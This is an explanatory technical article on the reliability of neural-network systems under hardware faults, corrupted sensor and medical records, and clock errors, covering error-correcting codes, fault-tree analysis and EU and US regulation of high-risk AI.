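*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the same method in a project that trained a language model on many separate computers. Each computer checks the weights it downloads, discards a damaged set and tries the next available version. The checksum takes up 32 bytes, so most of the extra storage a small device needs is for the second copy.

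A second copy also protects against interrupted updates. The device writes the new weights to a separate area, verifies their checksum, and only then marks them as the version to use. If the power fails halfway through, the old version still works.

A check at start-up does not detect later flips in working memory, so a device that runs for months should repeat it. A checksum also cannot detect weights that were already wrong when the developers calculated it. If the bug in *Orion* had damaged the weights before then, the checksum would still have matched. Running the network on a few known inputs would probably have revealed the problem.

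Reloading the weights does not help when low memory voltage keeps causing errors. At a bit error rate of 10⁻³, one million 8-bit weights contain about 8,000 wrong bits, and a fresh copy in the same memory would soon have about as many.

### Error-correcting codes and their memory cost

An error-correcting code can repair a flip without a second copy. It adds check bits, each of which records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd number of 1s. The groups overlap, so the pattern of mismatches identifies the wrong bit. With four data bits, a to d, three check bits are enough:

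| Check bit | Data bits in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, d |
| 2 | a, c, d |
| 3 | b, c, d |

If b flips, checks 1 and 3 fail but check 2 does not. Only b is covered by exactly those two checks, so the memory flips it back. If only one check fails, that check's own bit is wrong.

Longer blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which increases memory use by 12.5%. It corrects one flip per block and detects two. At an error rate of 10⁻⁶, one million 8-bit weights fill 125,000 blocks, and the chance that at least one block has two or more flips is about 0.03%. At 10⁻³, about 300 blocks would have more flips than the code can correct.

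Other codes can correct more errors but need more check bits. A conventional code used for comparison in *SANAI* (2026) needs 14 extra bits for every sixteen 8-bit weights, or about 11% more memory. *SANAI* saves this memory by adjusting some of the weights by two steps so that the weights themselves carry the check bits. In one network, this changed 11% of the weights. A small circuit detects errors, and slower software repairs them.

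### Limits on weights and activations

Software can also catch flips by looking for implausible weights. *RobustNCL* (2026) describes a method that records the normal range of weights during training. When the device later reads a weight outside this range, it substitutes a safe value. This method catches a weight of 10³⁸ but not a flip from 0.1 to 0.2.

Limits on activations, the outputs of a network's layers, work in a similar way. Ranger, the method in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), first runs the network on ordinary data to find the normal range of each layer's outputs. It then adds limits to selected layers and moves any out-of-range value to the nearest limit. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares this with clipping, which replaces such values with zero.

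Suppose a layer's outputs normally lie between 0 and 10, and a bit flip changes a correct value of 2 into 10³⁷. Ranger replaces it with 10, which is 8 too high, and clipping replaces it with 0, which is 2 too low. But if an extreme event, such as a record flood, produces a genuine value of 12, Ranger's 10 is much closer than clipping's 0.

In *FitAct*'s (2021) tests on an image network, clipping tolerated a higher error rate than Ranger. Accuracy fell sharply above 10⁻⁷ with Ranger and above 10⁻⁶ with clipping. The paper's own method, which sets finer limits within each layer, kept accuracy acceptable at 10⁻⁵.

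Such limits add little protection to 8-bit integer networks, because their layers already restrict outputs to a fixed range. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that Ranger's limits matched the existing ones in 91% of the layers tested.

### Training networks to be less sensitive

*LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, October 2026) describes a way to make networks less sensitive to bit flips before adding a code. The method estimates the damage from flipping a weight's top bit by multiplying how sensitive the network's error is to that weight by how much the flip changes the weight.

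How much a flip of the top bit changes a stored weight depends on the largest weight in the layer. In a common 8-bit format, one step equals the largest weight divided by 127, and a top-bit flip changes a weight by 128 steps. If the largest weight is 1.27, a top-bit flip in any weight in the layer changes that weight by 1.28, even if all the other weights are below 0.25. Reducing the largest weight to 0.254 cuts the change to 0.256.

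LEAN therefore continues training for ten more passes through the data, with a penalty on unusually large weights and on the sensitivity of the most sensitive 1%. Across nine combinations of image network and dataset, the number of highly sensitive weights fell by a factor of 5 to 13, and accuracy fell by at most 0.5 percentage points. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-18, on small photographs:

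| Measure | Ordinary training | LEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without flips | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Highly sensitive weights | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| Average damage per flip, 100 worst weights | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Weights that need a code | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Check bits, as a share of all weight bits | 18.0% | 4.8% |

The last two rows use a milder version of LEAN and show how much protection the network needs to meet a fixed target of 95% accuracy when 6% of the protected bits flip and no loss after 25 flips chosen to do the most harm. The penalty on large weights accounts for most of the improvement. By itself, it reduced the damage from 0.031 to 0.012, while the penalty on sensitivity alone hardly changed it.

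When 6% of the bits in the unprotected weights flipped, accuracy was 94.1% with LEAN and 88.0% with ordinary training, although the protected shares also differed. Rahaman and Bhunia tested random flips only at this rate and did not simulate the error-correcting code itself. The code can correct 12 errors in a block of 127 bits, but at a 6% error rate about 4% of blocks would contain more, so real accuracy could be somewhat lower.

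Training a network to handle faulty inputs does not necessarily protect it against damaged weights. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel tested a small digit-recognition network in August 2026, simulating damage by setting random weights to zero. Adversarial training made the network more sensitive to this damage, although it gave the lowest relative error under sensor faults in MuViS-C.

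They also tested pruning, which removes the smallest weights to save memory and then retrains the network. The results showed no clear pattern in whether pruning makes the remaining weights more critical. With 40% of the remaining weights set to zero, average accuracy was 70% without pruning, 94% after pruning 40% of the weights and 72% after pruning 80%. Each average comes from five runs, and without pruning the standard deviation was 31 percentage points, so the differences may be due to chance.

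A weight stuck at zero is a mild fault because it cannot dominate the other weights, as a weight with a flipped exponent bit can. Bacellar and colleagues tested actual bit flips and found that networks with at least 90% of their weights removed were more robust than dense networks of the same storage size.

### Putting sensitive layers on reliable chips

Some devices divide a network between two chips, much as split inference divides it between a device and a server. If one chip is more prone to errors, developers can give it the layers that tolerate errors best. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, December 2025) automates this choice. It tries many ways of assigning layers to two chips, injects faults into each version, and looks for a good compromise between speed, energy use and accuracy.

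The researchers flipped each of the lowest four bits of 16-bit weights and inputs with a probability of 20%. The table compares the accuracy of *AFarePart* with that of CNNParted, which considers only speed and energy:

| Network | CNNParted | *AFarePart* |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.5% | 69.2% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| ResNet18 | 70.5% | 81.2% |

On average across all the tests, *AFarePart* took about 9.7% longer and used about 4.3% more energy, but SqueezeNet's energy use rose by 29% to 40%.

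The accuracy losses are surprisingly large for such small flips. Flipping the four lowest bits changes a 16-bit number by at most 15 of 65,536 steps, or 0.02% of its range. The losses may be large because the weights used only a small part of that range, so that 15 steps were large compared with a typical weight. Debnath and colleagues left out flips in the high bits because they consider these too damaging for layer placement to fix. A device with high-bit errors would also need an error-correcting code or a clean copy of the weights, at least for its most sensitive layers.

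## Corrupted records: wrong patient, wrong time, wrong unit

A record can be wrong even if every stored bit is intact. In October 2026 Nova Biomedical, a US medical device company, announced a worldwide correction for the second generation of StatStrip, its hospital glucose meter. According to the company's explanation in the FDA's *Nova Biomedical® Announces Global Medical Device Correction for StatStrip® Glucose Hospital Meter* (2026), the previous patient's details may stay on the screen after staff scan a patient's barcode. If staff accept those details, the glucose result goes into the wrong patient's record.

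Nova Biomedical's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2026), sent to hospitals in July, states that the problem affects all versions of the meter's software but not the accuracy of its readings. The fault was in the software that handles patient identification, not in a neural network, and it appeared in normal use. Nova had received 24 reports of it by early August, according to OSUWMC's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), a memo to staff at a university hospital in Ohio. In July the company knew of no serious harm. The FDA nevertheless put the recall in its most serious class, and in late October it advised hospitals to use another meter, if they had one, until a software update arrived, as Newsroom America reported.

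A reading filed under the wrong patient can mislead staff about both patients. Suppose patient A has a glucose level of 240 mg/dL. A nurse then measures patient B at 60 mg/dL, but the meter still shows A's details and the nurse accepts them. Doctors who read A's record may withhold insulin that A needs. B's record shows no low reading, so B's hypoglycaemia may go untreated. A check for implausible values would miss the error, because 60 and 240 are both possible readings.

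An earlier StatStrip defect also put wrong results into medical records. According to the FDA's *Glucose and Glucose/Ketone Meter Correction*, it occurred when someone opened the screen of past results while the meter was still transmitting a new result. The FDA's database lists the cause as software design and the date of Nova's letter to customers as November 2024.

Sensors can also be misidentified. Suppose a technician installs one thermometer inside a greenhouse and another outside, but registers each as the other. On a night when it is 12 °C inside and 2 °C outside, the system takes 2 °C as the greenhouse temperature and switches the heater on. The added warmth appears in the "outdoor" channel, so the heater stays on however hot the greenhouse gets.

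### A clock that is one hour wrong

Suppose a temperature follows a smooth 24-hour cycle:

x(t) = m + A · sin(2πt/24)

Here t is the time in hours, m is the average and A is the amplitude, half the difference between the highest and lowest values. If the clock is wrong by d hours, the record for time t contains the value that belongs to time t + d. The error is

x(t + d) − x(t) = 2A · sin(πd/24) · cos(2π(t + d/2)/24)

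The cosine is at most 1, so the largest error is 2A · sin(πd/24). A clock error of one hour can therefore cause an error of up to 2A · sin(7.5°) ≈ 0.26A, or 26% of the amplitude.

| Clock error | Possible cause | Largest error, as a share of the amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | a clock that loses 2 seconds a day for five months | 2% |
| 1 hour | a missed change to summer time | 26% |
| 6 hours | a database that treats Chicago winter time as universal time | 141% |
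| 12 hours | confusion of a.m. and p.m. | 200% |

In a greenhouse that varies between 5 and 25 °C, a one-hour timestamp error changes the temperature recorded for a given time by up to 2.6 °C. The error is largest when the temperature is rising or falling fastest, and small near the daily maximum and minimum. Every recorded value is a real temperature from an hour earlier or later, so it passes any range check, and the daily average does not change.

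If only one sensor has a wrong clock, its readings also no longer line up with those from the other sensors. In the traffic example, a surge of cars passes one detector at 07:30 and reaches the next at 07:40. If the second detector's clock is 15 minutes slow, it records the surge at 07:25, five minutes before the first detector does. A network that has learned to use the first detector as an early warning for the second then combines the wrong readings.

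### Wrong units, wrong order and duplicates

A range check catches many unit errors but can miss the most dangerous ones. Suppose a replacement thermometer in a greenhouse reports degrees Fahrenheit, but the software expects Celsius and rejects anything above 45 °C. On a mild day, the software reads 60 °F (16 °C) as 60 °C and rejects it. On a freezing night, it reads 30 °F (−1 °C) as 30 °C, which passes the check, so the heater stays off.

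Putting readings in the wrong order can reverse a trend. If glucose is 140 mg/dL at 10:00 and 125 mg/dL at 10:05, it is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute. If the first reading arrives after the second and the database sorts readings by arrival time, glucose seems to be rising at the same rate. A controller that responds to the trend could then give more insulin when it should give less.

Duplicate records often come from attempts to prevent data loss. A gateway sends a record, the confirmation gets lost, and the gateway sends the record again. A repeated temperature reading may do no harm, but a repeated count of 30 cars becomes 60. If a 4-unit insulin dose is recorded twice, a controller that accounts for insulin still active in the body would count 8 units and might withhold a dose the user needs.

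### How forecasting models handle distorted timing

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models, most of them neural networks, on six datasets from electricity transformers, electricity customers and a weather station. Each model received 336 past readings per channel and forecast the next 96, once from a clean history and once from a corrupted one. The researchers injected faults at five severity levels into the part of the history that they judged most important for the forecast.

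| Injected fault | Median increase in squared error | Cases in which the error grew at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| A short disturbance, shifted or stretched in time | 3.7% | 0% |
| A disturbance in several channels with false timing, size or direction | 0.1% | 0% |
| A change in the signal's pattern, with missing readings around it | about 18,000% | 86% |
| A sensor fault that spreads to other channels | about 1,400% | 56% |

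Distorted timing did little harm here, and the models that were most accurate on clean data generally stayed the most accurate. In the last two tests, accuracy on clean data did not predict which models would perform well.

The gap is partly due to the position and size of the faults. One of the 21 models repeats the last reading. Its median error did not change in either timing test, so those faults usually left the last reading intact. If the data were rescaled in the usual way, the model's average error in the other two tests implies that the last reading was typically about 16 standard deviations from the values that followed. The largest fault in MuViS-C was 3 standard deviations. A range check would probably have rejected many of the faulty readings in those two tests before they reached a model.

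The pattern-change test also treats the original future values as correct, although the history shows a new trend, so a model that correctly follows real changes would score badly. Two simple recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, were barely affected, but their errors on clean data were 63% and 51% higher than the best model's.

In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) also found that distorted timing did little harm. They trained nine types of neural network on six datasets, including data from a small-scale water treatment plant, to forecast 30 readings from the previous 90. They injected ten kinds of disturbance into 10% of the sensors. One made a sensor sample too fast for a while and then repeat its last value until its timestamps were right again. Another made a sensor with a few fixed states, such as open and closed for a valve, report a state that does not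 exist.

A model's score for each disturbance is its clean error divided by its error under the disturbance, averaged over all severities. A score of 1 means no harm, and 0.5 corresponds to a doubled error. The overall score is the product of these scores, so ten scores of 0.9 give only 0.35. DLinear, a simple linear network, had the lowest error on clean data but also the lowest overall score, 0.28. LSTM had the highest overall score, 0.64, but nearly twice DLinear's clean error. The scores varied so much between datasets that small differences between models mean little.

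Windmann and colleagues give one detailed example, DLinear on the water treatment data. Outliers and a sensor that flipped between two valid states harmed its performance considerably, but sampling too fast or too slowly did no harm. Missing stretches of data were the worst disturbance across all networks and datasets.

Windmann and colleagues' 2026 benchmark shows that timing faults are sometimes harmful. They stretched or compressed half of a 96-hour history in up to half of the channels. Neither fault was the worst of the eight they tested for any model in the main comparison. But for Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting network not trained on these datasets, timing faults raised the squared error by up to 32% on road traffic data and 18% on transformer data, while wrong values such as noise and drift raised it by at most 12% and 15%. On the air-quality data, one timing fault changed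 the models' errors by 1% or less.

All three studies distorted only part of the history, so the models could still use the rest to work out the correct timing. None tested a clock that is an hour wrong throughout. The history would then be internally consistent, and a model may produce a forecast with the right shape at the wrong time. None tested wrong units or swapped sensors either.

### How wrong records affect retraining

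A wrong record can harm a model's output twice. It can first distort predictions while it is in the network's input window. But the record stays in the database, and developers may later use it to retrain the network.

Suppose a hospital trains a network to warn of hypoglycaemia. The StatStrip mix-up would add a false case to patient A's history and remove a real one from patient B's. If such mix-ups are rare and random, they have little effect on training. When a share q of outcomes comes from randomly chosen other patients, the network learns roughly

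learned risk = (1 − q) · true risk + q · average risk of all patients

With q = 5%, a true risk of 40% and an average risk of 2%, the learned risk is 38.1%. The mix-up endangers the two patients much more than it distorts the network's risk estimate.

Systematic errors do more damage because they do not average out. Suppose a network learns the greenhouse's daily temperature cycle from the time of day, and half of its training timestamps are an hour wrong. It learns a cycle that is about half an hour off, so even after the developers correct the clock, the network's estimates are wrong by up to 13% of the amplitude. If all the timestamps were an hour wrong, the estimates would match the records until the developers corrected the clock, and would then be wrong by up to 26%. The developers therefore have to correct the old timestamps and retrain the network when they fix the clock.

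Testing the network on stored data would not reveal the problem if the same clock had timestamped the test records. The developers need some test data timestamped by an independent clock.

### Which check catches which error

| Error | Useful check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A record changes in storage or transfer | checksum | a value that was already wrong |
| Wrong patient or device | compare the scanned identity with the record that will receive the result | a wristband on the wrong patient |
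| Wrong time | synchronise the clocks and store the time zone | a reading that waits in the sensor before it gets a timestamp |
| Wrong unit | store the unit with each value, and check the range | a wrong unit label on a plausible value |
| Wrong order | number the readings at the sensor | a counter that restarts after a power cut |
| Duplicate | give each reading a unique number and store it only once | a repeat that receives a new number |

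A checksum shows only whether a record has changed since the software calculated the checksum. A very simple checksum might add the patient's number to the glucose value, giving 77 for patient 17 and a reading of 60. If a storage fault changes the reading to 68, the sum becomes 85, and the mismatch reveals the error. But if the meter assigns the reading of 60 to patient 12 before it calculates the checksum, the sum is 72 both then and when the record reaches the database, so neither this checksum nor a stronger one would reveal the error.

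Clock synchronisation has to allow for the time that messages take to travel. A device notes when it sends a request (t₁) and receives the reply (t₄), and the server notes when it receives the request (t₂) and replies (t₃). The device's clock is then slow by

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) ÷ 2

If the four times are 0, 5.1, 5.2 and 0.3 seconds, the clock is slow by (5.1 + 4.9)/2 = 5 seconds. The formula assumes that both messages take equally long. It cannot correct a time-zone error, which arises when software misinterprets a correct clock. Storing universal time avoids this error, as well as the ambiguity in autumn when clocks go back and an hour of local time repeats.

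Comparing sensors can reveal errors that a check on a single record misses. If surges normally reach the second road detector ten minutes after the first detector, but suddenly seem to reach it five minutes before the first, one of the clocks is probably wrong. Swapped thermometers would also produce large residuals. These comparisons would not detect a clock error that all the sensors share.

### Records of origin

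A provenance record logs where a value came from and what happened to it. For a sensor reading, it could include the device, its location and software version, the unit, the times of measurement and arrival, and any later changes. The record helps operators find the data affected by an error, though it does not prevent the error. If one gateway's clock was wrong for 30 days, developers can correct or exclude those readings and keep the rest of the year's data for retraining.

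Whether a hospital can find the affected results depends on what it logged, as the two StatStrip defects show. According to the FDA's entry on the earlier defect, software version 0.0.13.45 fixed it, so a hospital that stored the version with each result could separate the results of older versions and check them. Storing the version would not narrow the search for the 2026 defect, which affects every version of the second-generation meter. To find those misassigned results, the hospital would need to log both the barcode that staff scanned and the patient whose details they accepted, then search for mismatches. If the meter kept only the accepted patient's details, a misassigned result would look the same as a correct one.

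## Several faults at once: analysing the whole system

Checks for wrong identities, clocks and units each detect one kind of error, but a system in use can have several faults at once, and different faults can produce the same symptom. For example, if a factory camera feeds a neural network on a small computer and the network starts giving slow, low-confidence answers, the lens may be dirty, the products may have changed, or the chip may be overheating. More than one of these may be true, so fixing one fault may not fully solve the problem.

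*From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) describes a system designed to identify every active cause and then choose a repair. The tests took place only on a laboratory bench, using a real circuit board, a physical camera, deliberately injected faults and an emulated network connection. The board ran three image-recognition networks. The abstract also mentions audio and time-series tasks, but the results cover only images.

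### Six groups of measurements

The system collects measurements from the whole path between the sensor and the answer:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sensor health | signal quality, drift, dropouts |
| Neural network | confidence, speed, how unusual the input is |
| Processor | instructions executed, failed memory look-ups |
| Accelerator (the circuit that runs the network) and memory | data transferred, error status |
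| Power and heat | voltage, temperature, clock speed |
| Communication | delay, packet loss |

It uses these to look for five causes: a degraded sensor, input data unlike the training data, a security-related anomaly, a hardware fault, and overload or overheating. Only the second concerns the limits of the neural network. Low confidence suggests a camera problem if sensor health is poor, and unfamiliar pictures if the camera is healthy.

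Five causes that can each be present or absent make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The system scores each combination by adding up the evidence for every cause in it, plus a correction for each pair, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, if the only possible causes are a sensor fault with evidence 2 and a hardware fault with evidence 1, "both" scores 3 without a correction and gets a probability of 64%. If the two faults produce overlapping symptoms, the system may have learned a correction of −2, which lowers the score of "both" to 1 and its probability to 20%. "Sensor fault only" is then the most likely diagnosis, at 53%. When Darvishi replaced this design with five separate yes-or-no decisions, the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 91.8% to 86.4%.

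### Missing and old measurements

Each measurement carries a timestamp, a sequence number and a validity flag. The system calculates the measurement's age and uses a mask to mark it as missing if it is invalid or older than a set limit, which works much like the expiry time for readings on a gateway. The diagnostic model receives the value, the mask and the age. During training, the software also hides random measurements.

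Darvishi then removed whole groups during testing. The table shows how often the system named exactly the right combination of causes, in percent:

| Groups missing | Full method | No gaps in training | Gaps filled with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | 90.9 | not reported |
| 1 | 89.6 | 85.8 | 82.7 |
| 2 | 85.7 | 77.6 | 72.4 |
| 3 | 78.9 | 65.2 | 59.3 |

These figures measure the diagnosis, not the accuracy of the image recognition. With three groups missing, the full method scores 19.6 percentage points higher than zero-filling, but 13.7 points of that lead disappear when the training data has no gaps. Masks alone therefore seem to help much less than training with missing data.

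The system can also reject its own diagnosis. It uses conformal prediction to list the combinations that remain plausible. A diagnosis is resolved if the list contains one combination, ambiguous if it contains several, and unsupported if it is empty. With three groups missing, 78.9% of diagnoses were correct and 22.7% were unsupported. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some of the diagnoses counted as correct must also have been unsupported.

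### Checking a repair before and after making it

The system can switch to another sensor, change the model or its numerical precision, adjust the clock speed, reset the accelerator, move the work to a server, or do nothing. If the diagnosis is resolved, it can choose any of these actions. If the diagnosis is ambiguous, it can choose only actions that suit the remaining combinations of faults. If the diagnosis is unsupported, it is limited to safe responses such as waiting or calling for help.

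Before acting, the system predicts the delay, energy use, output quality and remaining risk after each repair. It rejects a repair if the chance of breaking any of four limits is too high. The tolerated chance ε shrinks as the diagnosis becomes less certain. In simplified form,

ε = ε₀ · e^(−kU), but never below a set minimum

Here U is the uncertainty, which also rises when measurements are missing, and ε₀ and k are constants. Suppose the expected delay after a repair is 80 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 100. If the system tolerates a 5% chance of breaking the limit, it checks the 95th percentile, which is 96 milliseconds, and allows the repair. If kU rises to 1, the tolerance falls to 1.8%, so the system checks the 98.2nd percentile, which is 101 milliseconds, and rejects the repair. If no repair passes, the system enters a safe state instead of relaxing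 its limits.

Afterwards, it checks that the change took effect, that the service is back within its limits and that the expected improvement has appeared. Without this check, the share of accepted repairs that had not worked rose from 1.1% to 7.4%.

Darvishi compared the full controller with one that looks up the standard repair for the most likely cause. The full controller broke at least one limit in 2.7% of its repairs, compared with 16.8% for the lookup controller, partly because the full controller did not attempt repairs in the most doubtful cases. However, the full controller's published results are inconsistent. It attempted a repair in 86.8% of cases and succeeded in 92.4% of those, or about 80% of all cases, but the paper's breakdown of outcomes gives 87.4%. For the two simpler controllers, the same calculation matches the published totals. Darvishi also calls some of the results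 "provisional", so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

The system has another weakness that better diagnosis cannot remove. Its supervisor runs on the same chip as the neural network and relies on the same clock for every timestamp. Darvishi assumes that the supervisor and clock keep working, but if the board loses power, the supervisor fails along with the network.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

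Engineers look for such weaknesses before they build a system. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each part, the engineers list the ways it can fail, what happens to the whole system, and how anyone would notice. For the greenhouse, part of the list could be:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on a freezing night | How the system could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | sticks at 21 °C | heater stays off | comparison with a second thermometer |
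| Gateway | sends an old reading as new | heater starts late | time of measurement |
| Neural network | forecasts mild weather from correct readings | heater stays off | comparison with the later temperature, too late for that night |
| Heater switch | does not close | no heat | temperature keeps falling |

Many teams score each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A stuck thermometer might get 9 × 2 × 8 = 144 and a broken heater switch 9 × 2 × 2 = 36. The products help teams prioritise the work, but they don't show that the thermometer fault is four times as risky, because the scores are only rankings.

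A neural network is hard to include in such a table. Engineers can list a few physical defects for a switch, but a network has millions of weights, and no single weight is the defect behind a wrong forecast. It is more practical to list the ways the output can be wrong, such as being too high, too low, late or absent, and then work out how the next part of the system would respond to each.

### Fault trees and common causes

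FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. A fault tree works in the other direction, starting with the event to avoid, such as frozen plants, and tracing it back to combinations of causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

Suppose the greenhouse has two thermometers, and each fails on 1% of nights. The system can manage with one, so both failures lead to an AND gate. If they are independent, both fail on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of nights. Now suppose a tenth of each thermometer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. The chance that both fail is then

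((1 − β)p)² + βp

where p is the chance that one thermometer fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause. With p = 1% and β = 0.1, this gives 0.0081% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure for independent failures.

A third thermometer on the same power supply would barely help, since the chance that all three fail is still 0.1%. Halving β would cut the risk with two thermometers to about 0.06%. Separate power supplies, or thermometers from different manufacturers, can therefore reduce the risk more than extra copies can. β is hard to estimate because failures that disable everything at once are rare, and a small installation may never have recorded one.

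Using an AND gate also assumes that the software can identify the faulty thermometer. It can when the fault is declared, but with only two thermometers it cannot determine which one has a silent fault.

The complete tree has an OR gate at the top. Suppose that on a freezing night both thermometers fail with a probability of 0.11%, the heater fails with a probability of 0.05%, and the neural network misses the frost despite correct readings with a probability of 2%. The chance of frozen plants is then about 2.2%. With only one thermometer, it would be 3.0%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the neural network.

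Adding a second network may not solve this. If each network misses 2% of frosts independently, both will miss the same frost 0.04% of the time. But two networks trained on the same records will probably miss frosts on the same unusual nights. If half of their misses are shared, the formula raises that figure to about 1%.

### Why a network has no constant failure rate

The 2% in this tree is a weaker number than the others. For electronic parts, engineers often assume a constant failure rate λ, so that the chance of a failure within time t is

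1 − e^(−λt)

This means that a part that works now is as likely to fail in the next hour as in any later one. It is a fair description of random events such as neutron-induced bit flips in the chip that runs the network.

With intact weights and the same arithmetic, the network always produces the same output from the same readings, so whether its forecast is wrong depends on the weather, not on how long it has been running. Suppose it misses 0.5% of frosts on bare ground and 5% on snow. At a site where 10% of freezing nights have snow cover, it misses about 1% of frosts overall, but at a site where 40% do, it misses 2.3%. An engineer who measured the rate at the first site and applied it to the second would underestimate the risk by more than half.

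Wrong forecasts also come in clusters. If the chance of a miss were a constant 1% per night, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But during a three-day cold spell unlike anything in the training data, the network could be almost certain to miss all three nights. If 10,000 greenhouses run the same network, they may all lose their heating on the same night. A worn-out thermometer can be replaced with a new one of the same type, but replacing the network with an identical copy doesn't help because the copy makes the same mistake.

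Engineers can still include a neural network in a fault tree, but they should give it a separate failure probability for each kind of condition and state how often each condition occurs. The calculation does not cover conditions they did not anticipate.

### Fault injection

Fault injection supplies some of the missing numbers. The team runs the system normally, introduces a known fault from the FMEA list, and records whether the system detects it, how the system responds and whether the service keeps running. In Darvishi's tests, the equipment that injected the faults also logged them, and the diagnostic model had no access to that log.

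The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of causes and severities. If each of five causes can be absent or present at one of five severities, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. Darvishi tested all 32 combinations of causes at one or more severities, but varied severity and timing more thoroughly only for the ten pairs of causes.

Pairs matter because two faults can do more harm together than separately. Darvishi measures this as

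interaction = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second + value without faults

Suppose a neural network normally takes 13 milliseconds to answer, 15 with a sensor fault, 20 with an overheated chip and 30 with both. The interaction between the two faults adds 30 − 15 − 20 + 13 = 8 milliseconds, which testing each fault separately would not have revealed.

A diagnostic model may also learn to recognise only the faults in its training set. When Darvishi tested combinations that were absent from training, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.9%. It fell to 86.8% when the board ran an image network that was also absent from training. Both results are still respectable, but the new combinations consisted of causes that were in the training set, and accuracy could be lower for an entirely new kind of fault.

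Fault injection tests how the system responds to a fault, so estimates of how often faults occur have to come from elsewhere, such as field records. If those records show two stuck thermometers a year and the system misses 5% of injected ones, the operator can expect one missed fault every ten years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one fault in 1,000 takes about 3,000 injections without a miss, and the result holds only if the injected faults resemble the real ones.

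### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be robust. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, says they must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Developers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They "may" use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so the article does not require a second sensor or server. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If the system keeps learning in service, they must limit the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. The article also requires protection against attacks, such as tampering with training data.

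Recital 75, in the explanatory introduction to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when it detects certain anomalies.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses that the act lists in its Annex III. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) names critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas.
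- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Machinery will get equivalent requirements through its own law by the same date.

A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

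The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The term covers only components that the developer intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A traffic forecast meant to prevent collisions would probably qualify, but one meant only to shorten journeys probably would not, even if both used the same network and road detectors.

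### US guidance on medical devices

The US has no direct equivalent of Article 15 for medical AI. The FDA regulates the device as a whole, including its software. Programs that support doctors' decisions are exempt only if they meet four conditions. One is that they do not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, as Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains. Software that interprets a stream of glucose readings would probably fail this condition.

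The FDA published its most relevant guidance, on managing AI devices throughout their life, as a draft in January 2025. In April 2026 the head of the agency's device centre said that it still planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish as resources permit. The guidance encourages testing on representative groups of patients and monitoring after sale for declines in performance, according to *AI as health care* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

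The FDA has finalised another document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its AI before the device goes on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make those changes to an approved device without a further application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. In principle, such a plan could cover retraining a network to tolerate missing readings. The recommendations are not binding, although separate rules on quality management and cybersecurity are.

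### What engineers still have to decide

Article 15 sets no maximum failure probability, no number of sensors and no list of faults to test. Future standards may fill some of these gaps. Until then, engineers have to set the requirements themselves, including how old a reading may be, how uncertain a diagnosis may be before the system stops acting on it, and which combinations of faults the system must survive.

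They also have to decide what a safe interruption is for their device, as the designers of insulin pumps did when they chose different fallback modes. They face a similar choice when stating accuracy, because Article 15 does not specify whether the figure should describe the system with complete data or with a failed sensor. A developer who reports only the first may comply without telling the buyer how the system behaves when faults occur.

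Adding redundant parts does not guarantee a much more reliable system. The greenhouse's designer could add a third thermometer to the shared power supply and call it a backup, but it would lower the risk of frozen plants by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.
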